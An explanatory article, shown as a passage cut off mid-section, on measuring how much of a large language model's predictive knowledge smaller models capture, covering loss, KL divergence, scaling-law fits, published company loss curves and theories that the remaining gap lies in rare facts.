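# How much of a large language model's predictive knowledge a much smaller model can capture

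## What predictive knowledge is and how to measure a small model's share of it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of fifty thousand entries or more. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. A model's size is its number of parameters. Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study the effect of size, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

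Predictive knowledge is whatever lets a model give high probability to what actually comes next, in text or in the world. It includes more than grammar. A model that gives a high probability to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" holds, in some form, a fact about Australia. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after a question about whether a bill will pass, it has something like a forecast. Large models have more predictive knowledge but cost more to run, so it matters how much of it would fit into a model tens or thousands of times smaller. It matters just as much whether the missing knowledge is spread thinly across everything or concentrated in a few rare cases where the small model has almost none.

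### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of prediction is the loss, or cross-entropy. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to it, take the natural logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the text before it)

The unit is the nat (with base-2 logarithms it would be the bit, and one nat is 1.44 bits). A probability of 1 on the right token adds nothing to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot.

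Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so some writers call the loss "log-perplexity". In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes machine learning textbooks, a model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to every correct token has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size.

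Loss also measures compression. A good predictor can store likely tokens in very few bits, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. No predictor gets the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She ordered a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss as an irreducible error plus a term that shrinks as parameters and training data grow. A large model and a small one can differ only in the second term.

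### Two models on one sentence

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are in the running. The numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Large model (P) | Small model (Q) | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) | Difference, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.30 | −1.322 | −0.106 | 0.22 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.609 | −0.032 | 0.08 |
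| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.227 | 0.60 |

The text continues with "Canberra". The large model's loss on that token is −ln 0.90, or 0.11 nats, and the small model's is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The gap is 0.41 nats.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with Q when the tokens come from P. Here it is 0.227 nats, the sum of the fifth column. It is below 0.41 because it averages over every token the large model might have written. The small model's loss is higher on "Canberra", which the large model writes 90% of the time, but lower on "Sydney", which it writes 8% of the time. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives 0.314 nats.

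Total variation distance is half the sum of the last column, 0.30. It is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and the remaining 0.70 is their overlap. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one propose tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. When the models sample their tokens at random, the chance of acceptance is exactly the overlap, or one minus the total variation distance. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) starts from this identity.

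The small model's flatter distribution is realistic. *REAL Sampling* (2024) compared Pythia models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters on about nine million tokens of Wikipedia, and the small model spread its probability more widely in 90.2% of contexts. The paper's explanation is that a model that cannot learn the right distribution gets a lower loss by putting some probability on many words, because the logarithmic loss is huge when the word that comes next was given a probability near zero.

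A developer can make a small model in several ways. One is to train it on text. Another is distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student's target at each position is the teacher's full list of probabilities, rather than only the token that actually came next. Busbridge and colleagues note that this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between teacher and student. Pruning deletes parameters, or whole layers of them, from a trained large model. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits, for instance four instead of sixteen, so the model takes up less memory.

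### Prediction, fidelity and accuracy

A small model can be judged by its loss, fidelity or accuracy. Loss measures how well it predicts real data. KL divergence and total variation measure fidelity, which is how closely its probabilities match the large model's, whether or not either is right. Accuracy is how often its final answer is correct. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished matching a teacher from predicting unseen data, after finding students whose predictions differed considerably from their teachers' even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly.

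A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the large model gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong town as an obscure chemist's birthplace, a small model with exactly the same probabilities has perfect fidelity but a high loss and a wrong answer. In the Australian sentence, a small model that gives 0.99 to "Canberra" and 0.005 to each of the others has a loss of 0.01 nats on that token, which is better than the large model's 0.11, but the KL divergence between them is 0.16.

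Two models can also have the same accuracy but disagree on many questions. Suppose a large model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a compressed copy gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 that the large model missed. Both are 70% accurate, even though 100 answers changed between correct and incorrect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore counts such changes and separates "capability" metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from "distance" metrics, such as KL divergence.

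Loss and accuracy can even rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on those 90 and 0.2 on the other ten. Its loss is 0.36 nats per question. A second model answers 95 correctly, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on those 95 but only 0.0001 on the other five. Its loss is 0.47 nats per question, which is worse despite its higher accuracy, because it is so confident in its few errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

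In current models, the larger source of divergence between loss and capability is the training done after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The usual loss figure leaves out this later training because it describes the "raw" pretrained model, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For example, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

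Loss is still a useful guide in general. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) found that perplexity predicts a model's behaviour better than either its size or the computation used to train it. That finding concerns pretraining, though, and a good score on a reasoning test is weak evidence that a small model has a large model's knowledge. The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants correct facts, about Australia for example, needs a model with low loss or high accuracy, while someone who wants to use little computation to predict what a particular large model would say needs a model with high fidelity, which reproduces the large model's errors too.

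### Share captured, and why the percentage moves

To say that a small model has "90% of the knowledge" of a large one, one has to fix a zero point. The share captured is the small model's improvement over some baseline, divided by the large model's improvement over the same baseline:

share captured = (baseline loss − small model's loss) / (baseline loss − large model's loss)

The irreducible part of the loss cancels out of both differences, so we don't need to know its exact size, which nobody does. The choice of baseline does affect the measured share. Suppose the large model has a loss of 2.0 nats and the small one 2.4, and we compare them with three baselines: uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, a model that uses only the overall frequency of each word, and a tiny trained model. The losses are again invented, except the one for uniform guessing, which is ln 50,000.

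| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Share captured, in nats | Share captured, in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.8 | 95% | 99.99% |
| Word frequencies | 7.5 | 93% | 99.8% |
| Tiny model | 3.0 | 60% | 71% |

Every row uses the same two models. Uniform guessing predicts so badly that, measured against it, any working model seems to capture nearly all of the large model's knowledge. Word frequencies are a more demanding zero point and are easy to compute. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) built one model from the token frequencies in Pythia's training text and another from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. A tiny model is a more demanding zero point still, since it already has most of the grammar and the most common facts, and the share then measures what size adds beyond them.

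A model's loss can fall a long way before its grammar improves. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks both during the training of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, measuring grammar with BLiMP, a test of which of two sentences is grammatical, on which guessing scores 50%. The loss was 11.04 nats after two training steps, no better than uniform guessing, then 8.19 after 128 steps, 5.43 after 1,000 and 4.71 after 2,000. By step 128 the model had made 45% of the improvement in loss it would make by step 2,000, but its grammar score was 51%, indistinguishable from chance. By step 1,000 it had made 89% of the improvement in loss but only 68% of the improvement in grammar over chance. These figures compare stages of one model rather than models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same, so measuring from uniform guessing also overstates how much any small model has captured.

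Converting loss to perplexity also changes the share, as the last column of the table shows, because the exponential greatly stretches the distance to a bad baseline. The choice between nats and bits has no effect on the share, since switching from nats to bits multiplies every loss by 1.44.

Tokens cause a subtler problem. Two models may cut the same text into different pieces, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions. Say one model splits a passage of 1,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English) into 250 tokens with a loss of 2.4 nats each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 2.9. The second model looks worse per token, yet its total is 580 nats against 600, so it predicted the passage better. The remedy is to divide by bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

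bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss / ln 2

which comes to 0.87 for the 250-token model and 0.84 for the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this worry about OpenAI's published losses, since the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A small model's measured share also varies with the choice of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of material from the company's own codebase. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 separate domains of English and code because a loss on one kind of text need not carry over to others. A small model's share on source code may be a poor guide to its share on medical case reports.

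### The same average, two different gaps

Even with baseline, unit and text all settled, the share captured is an average, and very different models can have the same one. Suppose a small model's loss is 0.1 nats above a large model's. The gap may be 0.1 on every token. Then wherever the large model gives the right word a probability of 0.50, the small one gives it 0.45, and hardly anyone would notice. Or the gap may be zero on 98% of tokens and 5 nats on the remaining 2%, which also averages 0.1. Five nats is a factor of 148. Where the large model gives the right word 0.75, the small one gives it 0.005, which for practical purposes means that it does not have the answer. In a text of 1,000 tokens there would be twenty such places, and if those twenty are the names, dates and results that a reader came for, the small model is a poor substitute despite its excellent average. Which of these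 pictures is closer to the truth is what the evidence has to settle. (Real gaps are messier, since a small model also beats the large one on some tokens and the average nets those off.)

An average hides how a difference is spread across tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) takes pairs of prompts that differ in a few "pivotal" tokens and calculates what proportion of the difference in perplexity falls on those tokens. Felicio's measurements bear more directly on how concentrated the divergence between two models is. They cover 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models and record how often a copy's top choice of token differs from the original's. Within one model and one body of text, that rate grows roughly as the square root of the average KL divergence, but the multiplier ranges from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. An average KL divergence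 of 0.04 nats could thus mean a changed top choice on 2.6% of tokens or on 11%. The rate is low on text such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a few tokens carry most of the divergence, because even a very large divergence at one token can change only one top choice. The rate follows total variation more consistently, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Each copy was compared with the model it was made from, and independently trained small models may behave differently.

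People who suspect a concentrated gap tend to say that small models lose "the tail", the rare part of a distribution. The word has four meanings here, and they do not pick out the same tokens:

- Rare words are those that seldom occur in text, such as "Ouagadougou". A rare word can be easy to predict, for instance when the same article has already used it five times.
- Rare facts are those that few documents mention. The words may be perfectly common: an obscure chemist may have been born in London.
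- Rare positions of large disagreement are the places in a text where the two models' probabilities lie far apart, like the 2% above. They may turn out to involve rare words or rare facts, or a step in a calculation, and only measurement can show which.
- Unlikely next tokens are the low-probability entries in a single prediction, such as "Melbourne" at 0.02 in the large model's list.

Evidence about one of these tails is not automatically evidence about another. For example, Felicio grouped together all tokens outside the original model's 64 most likely at each position, and using the full vocabulary instead gave a KL divergence only about 0.3% larger at the median. How probability is divided among unlikely next tokens therefore hardly affects the total for those compressed copies, but this result does not show whether the copies had lost rare facts.

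## How much the average prediction error falls with model size

On average, a small model predicts text only a little worse than a large one, and the gap narrows in a regular way as the small model grows. Researchers know this from training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to their losses. The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and then used the results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their formula is:

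L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

- E is the irreducible error.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from having too few parameters. A sets its height and α sets how fast it falls. When α is 0.35, a model with ten times as many parameters has a size term 2.2 times smaller.
- B/D^β is the loss that comes from having seen too little text, and it works the same way.

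Two sets of coefficients are in circulation:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The second row gives corrected coefficients from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and found that the original coefficients fitted those points badly. One cause was that the 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected coefficients imply that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio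 Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, whereas the original ones imply about 70.

Both fits describe the text and training methods of 2022. A developer today would reach a lower loss with the same N and D, but the fits still show the shape of the curve.

### From one billion to one trillion parameters

If every model had unlimited training text, the last term would disappear, leaving only the effect of size. With the corrected coefficients, a model with 1 billion parameters has a size term of 482.01 / (10⁹)^0.3478, which is 482.01 / 1,350, or 0.357 nats. Adding the irreducible 1.817 gives a loss of 2.174. The other rows use the same calculation. The last two columns give the share captured when the large model has 1 trillion parameters. One column uses uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens as the baseline, and the other uses a model with 100 million parameters.

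| Parameters | Size term | Loss | Gap to 1 trillion | Share, from uniform guessing | Share, from 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | 2.613 | 0.763 | 91.5% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.174 | 0.325 | 96.4% | 57% |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.978 | 0.128 | 98.6% | 83% |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.889 | 0.040 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.850 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A model a thousand times smaller captures 96% of the large model's improvement over blind guessing, but only 57% of its improvement over a model that already writes passable English. The average error of the model with 1 billion parameters is 0.325 nats higher than the largest model's, which means that the probability it gives the right token is, as a geometric mean, 72% of the probability the largest model gives it. This ratio rises to 88% for 10 billion parameters and 96% for 100 billion.

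The shares are high because the returns to size diminish quickly. Every tenfold increase in parameters removes 55% of the remaining size term. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197 nats, while going from 100 billion to 1 trillion lowers it by 0.040.

Hoffmann's own coefficients put every loss in the table about 0.12 nats lower but give the same shares to the nearest percentage point. The two fits differ mainly in E, which doesn't affect the shares, and in the data term, which drops out under the assumption of unlimited text.

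### What more data can close

Training text is limited, so a small model may predict worse partly because it is undertrained. Suppose a developer trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters is then trained on 2 trillion tokens and has a loss of 1.955 nats. One with 10 billion parameters is trained on 200 billion tokens and has a loss of 2.131 nats, which is 0.176 nats higher.

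Further training on new text can remove the small model's data term of 0.153 nats, which would close 87% of the gap. The remaining 0.022 nats come from the size term and would stay even after infinite training. A model with 1 billion parameters starts 0.575 nats behind the same large model, and data can close only 62% of that. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) call the part that data can close "learnable via data scaling" and the rest "learnable via model scaling", which they argue lies in rare and complex tasks.

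By this arithmetic, any model with more than about 15 billion parameters could eventually match the one with 100 billion, provided that the large model stops at 2 trillion tokens. Getting there would be expensive. A model with 20 billion parameters would need around 210 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as the large model used. Since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the small model would cost about twenty times as much to train. It would be cheaper to run afterwards, which is why developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. And if the large model gets more text as well, the target moves. (All of this applies to models that learn from ordinary text. A student that learns from a large model's outputs follows a scaling law of its own.)

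### How far to trust the curve

The largest models in Hoffmann's data had about 16 billion parameters. The rows for 1 billion and 10 billion are within that range, but the rows for 100 billion and 1 trillion are extrapolations to about 6 and 60 times the size of the largest models. The assumption of unlimited text is also an extrapolation, since no model in the data was trained on more than 500 billion tokens.

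Ordinary statistical error changes the main result only slightly. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.02 for α. If α is 0.02 higher or lower and the size term at 1 billion parameters stays fixed, the share captured by the 1-billion-parameter model changes from 57% to 56% or 59%.

A more serious problem is that very different curves can fit the same points almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual five-coefficient law by the standard method to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Hoffmann data. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the computation needed to reach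 a given loss.

Part of that spread came from poor fitting, because the standard method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better fitting does not remove the ambiguity, since two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit on an artificial dataset still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors make the uncertainty in the loss look larger than it is, because the curve is nearly flat at that distance and a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about computation. The shares for 1 billion and 10 billion parameters are fairly reliable, since most of the gap they measure lies between sizes that Hoffmann's team trained. The 95% for the model with 100 billion parameters is much less certain, because it depends on how much a further tenfold increase would add, and the data provide little evidence of where the curve levels off. A power law may also not hold over the whole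 extrapolated range, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of much stronger models: the company's base models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve. Pachocki wants developers to use loss and other measures to agree on limits that they will not cross until their safety methods have caught up.

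The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside two capability scores, each combining results from many tests. The losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the strongest model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses, and the scores on Anthropic's index, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's public index gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

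| Model | Loss (nats) | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | | |

Pachocki links several of these losses to specific abilities, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). At a loss of 0.99, a model could hold a fluent conversation, and at 0.91 it could usefully reason step by step in writing. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began solving long-standing open mathematical problems one after another.

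The average prediction error falls by 0.23 nats from GPT-3.5 to the later, mathematician-level model, equivalent to a rise in the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 0.37 to 0.47. GPT-3.5 captures 98% of the later model's improvement over uniform guessing across a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Few people would say that GPT-3.5 had 98% of the later model's knowledge, so uniform guessing is too low a baseline here as well.

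These losses cannot be used directly in Hoffmann's formula, because the curves mix the effect of size with the effects of better data and better algorithms. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Either larger models or a better training method could have caused the faster fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two. Raschka also says that developers can still tune the proportion of code in the training text. This matters for OpenAI's figures in particular, since a model that trains on more code will probably get a lower loss on code whatever its size.

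Within the OpenAI series, comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o comes closest to testing the effect of size. Mowshowitz identifies GPT-4.5 as the only larger model in a period when pretraining otherwise changed little. Its loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, but OpenAI released it nine months later and may have changed more than its size.

Better data and methods can let a small new model outperform a large old one. Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, scores 115.5 on Epoch AI's index. Gopher (2021, 280 billion parameters) scores 104.0, and PaLM (2022, 540 billion) scores 114.6. These scores are very uncertain (the range for the Llama model is 94 to 121), and they measure performance on tests, not loss. Still, the share of a large model's predictive knowledge that a small model captures depends on whether the two models are from the same generation.

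Anthropic, like OpenAI, measures loss on its own private code. OpenAI does so because its codebase has never been public, so a model cannot have memorized it. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI built that model, OpenAI staff call the codebase *GPT 4.5*'s best held-out test and joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code. The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, and oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. OpenAI's held-out code sample is also small. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

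### A small gap in loss, a large gap in ability

Pachocki treats loss as the central measure of a model's intelligence. On this view, pretraining creates the intelligence and later methods mostly make use of it. The main evidence is that models could do something new each time the loss fell far enough, as the list of abilities above shows. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

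The table supports Kaplan on this point. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on that index. The same models score 130, 134 and 142 on Epoch AI's index, so the result does not depend on one company's scoring method.

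Some of the difference comes from how the models produce their answers. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at a high setting, where they write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. GPT-4o does not do this. Such reasoning can greatly improve an answer, but it does not lower the loss, as Pachocki also acknowledges.

The timing also supports this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. Meanwhile, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, but Epoch AI's score rose from 125.8 for the first to 152.0 for the second.

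Within the Llama 3.1 family, the model with 405 billion parameters scores 127.7 on Epoch AI's index, the one with 70 billion scores 125.1, and the one with 8 billion scores 115.5. The score thus drops by about 12 points when the model is fifty times smaller, slightly less than the 14-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 at equal loss. The comparison is rough because the error bars on the Llama scores overlap, but later training can evidently matter as much as a very large difference in size.

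All of this is consistent with Pachocki's claim about where the ability comes from. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by about 10 points, and neither is a reasoning model, so a lower loss seems to help when the later training is similar. Reinforcement learning also would not have worked as well on a model that could not already reason a little, which is roughly what Pachocki says GPT-4 made possible. Raschka says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If that is right, a small model's loss is a reasonable measure of how much it knows but a poor measure of what it can do with that knowledge.

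Test results track loss much more closely among base models, which have not yet had any reinforcement learning. Accuracy usually rises as loss falls, and researchers can often forecast a large model's accuracy from small ones. But the relation is rarely a straight line. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a certain value, then improve quickly, so two models on either side of that value can have similar losses and very different scores.

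One reason for such jumps is that many tasks require a long run of correct choices. Suppose a proof has 50 steps at which a wrong move is fatal. A model that makes the right move with a probability of 0.98 each time completes the proof 36% of the time. A model that does so with a probability of 0.95 completes it 8% of the time. At those steps their losses differ by only 0.031 nats. If one token in ten is such a step and the models are equal everywhere else, the difference in average loss is 0.003 nats, less than a tenth of the gap between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters in the worked example. (The numbers are invented, and real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes.)

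Another reason is that the size of the irreducible error is unknown. 杨 reports Pachocki's caveat that close to this floor, a tiny fall in loss may bring a large gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3 nats, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.6, the same fall would have removed 59%. A given gap between two models is also larger relative to the avoidable error when the large model is closer to the floor. A small model that is 0.05 nats behind has 10% more avoidable error than a large model 0.5 nats above the floor, and 50% more than one only 0.1 nats above it.

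## Why the remaining gap might lie in rare and complex material

Loss curves show how big the gap between a small and a large model is, but not which parts of the text it comes from. A common argument is that it comes from rare material. Items of knowledge, such as facts, skills and rules of grammar, differ enormously in how often they are needed to predict text, and their frequencies follow a power law. A model can store only a limited number of items, and training favours the common ones because learning them reduces the loss most. If all this is right, a small model captures the common items about as well as a large one does but lacks a great many rare ones.

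### A billion facts

Suppose there are a billion facts, ranked by how often text mentions them, and that a fact's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. Text then mentions the second fact half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. (Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.) The top n facts account for this share of all mentions:

share = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10⁹)

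A sum of this kind is close to ln n + 0.577, which gives 16.7 for the top 10 million facts and 21.3 for all one billion. A model that holds only the top 1% of the facts therefore covers 78% of the mentions.

The answer is sensitive to how fast the frequencies fall. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank^s, then s is 1 in the example above, and small increases in s make a big difference:

| Facts the model holds | s = 1 | s = 1.083 | s = 1.24 |
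|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 68% | 84% | 97.4% |
| Top 1% | 78% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Top 10% | 89% | 96% | 99.6% |

A steeper power law makes a small model look better on ordinary text without giving it any more facts. The model that holds 1% of the facts fails on more than one mention in five when the exponent is 1, but on about one in eighty when it is 1.24. In both cases it lacks the same 990 million facts and would score 1% on an exam with one question on each fact.

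Some evidence supports the steeper value. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, counted how often 65,026 research concepts occur in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and estimated an exponent of 1.23. But no single exponent fits the whole list. The local exponent is about 1 among broad fields and 3 to 4 among niche topics, so the rarest topics are much rarer than a single power law would predict. Research topics are also only a stand-in for facts in general.

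A small model may miss rare facts partly because its training text seldom mentions them. In a text with a trillion mentions of facts, the least common of the billion facts would appear 47 times if the exponent were 1, but only once or twice if it were 1.24. At the higher exponent, even a large model might not learn that fact.

### The quantization model

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) expresses the argument in a very simple mathematical model. Each example contains one feature, which determines the right answer. The learner memorizes the answer for each feature in its training examples and fails only when a feature is new. If feature i has frequency θᵢ, the chance of an error after n examples is therefore the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ over all features. When the frequencies are proportional to 1/rank^(1+α), the error shrinks as n^(−α/(1+α)). If α is 1, a hundred times as many examples reduce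 the error by a factor of ten.

Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so the theory covers how error depends on the amount of data but not on the size of the model. Frequencies that fall exponentially also produce a power law in the error, although a steeper one than real models show. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that frequencies in the data follow a power law.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. (The name is unrelated to quantization, the compression method.) They also suppose that a well-trained model learns quanta in order of usefulness, and that text requires the kth quantum with a frequency proportional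 to 1/k^(1+α).

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that the loss on it is b without that quantum and a with it. A model with the n most useful quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the proportion of tokens that need a quantum it lacks. That proportion is the sum of all the frequencies beyond rank n, which shrinks as n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and so

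loss − a ∝ N^−α

This has the same form as the size term in Hoffmann's formula. On this reading, that term falls by 55% in a model ten times larger because 55% fewer tokens depend on a quantum the model lacks.

Michaud's team built an artificial dataset to see whether real networks could behave this way. It had 500 puzzles, and solving each one meant determining whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, according to a power law. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss fell smoothly, but each puzzle went abruptly from unsolved to solved, roughly in order from most to least common. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden gains. The experiment does not show that ordinary text consists of such puzzles.

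The team took 10,000 tokens from ordinary text that the smallest Pythia model they studied predicts confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training, assuming that such tokens rely on the same quantum. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of cases where the model continues a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.083, because the loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083. The difference is within the uncertainty of the method, which the team puts at 0.2 or more.

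This is only weak support. An exponent of 0.083 is close to those of the earliest scaling laws, which Liu explains in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* were biased because they assumed an irreducible error of zero. The corrected Hoffmann exponent would instead predict 1.348, which is also within 0.2 of the measured value. Smith's count of research concepts also gives 1.24, a match that Smith's team finds striking but that may be a coincidence for the same reason.

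Another prediction fits the data less well. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any quantum, the two exponents in Hoffmann's formula should satisfy β = α/(1 + α). In the corrected fit, α is 0.348, which gives a predicted β of 0.258, but the fitted β is 0.366. The original fit comes closer, with a fitted β of 0.285 and a predicted β of 0.253.

### Frequency times strength

In the simplest version of the quantization model, every item is equally helpful whenever it comes up. Huang and colleagues drop that assumption and also examine what happens during training.

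They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which the network has to calculate some output numbers from 1,024 input numbers. Each task depends on its own part of the input and has several features. The strongest feature explains much of the answer, and the others explain progressively less. All the tasks share a bottleneck of N numbers, the network's width, through which the input has to pass. Huang's team proved that the network gets the lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility, where

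utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

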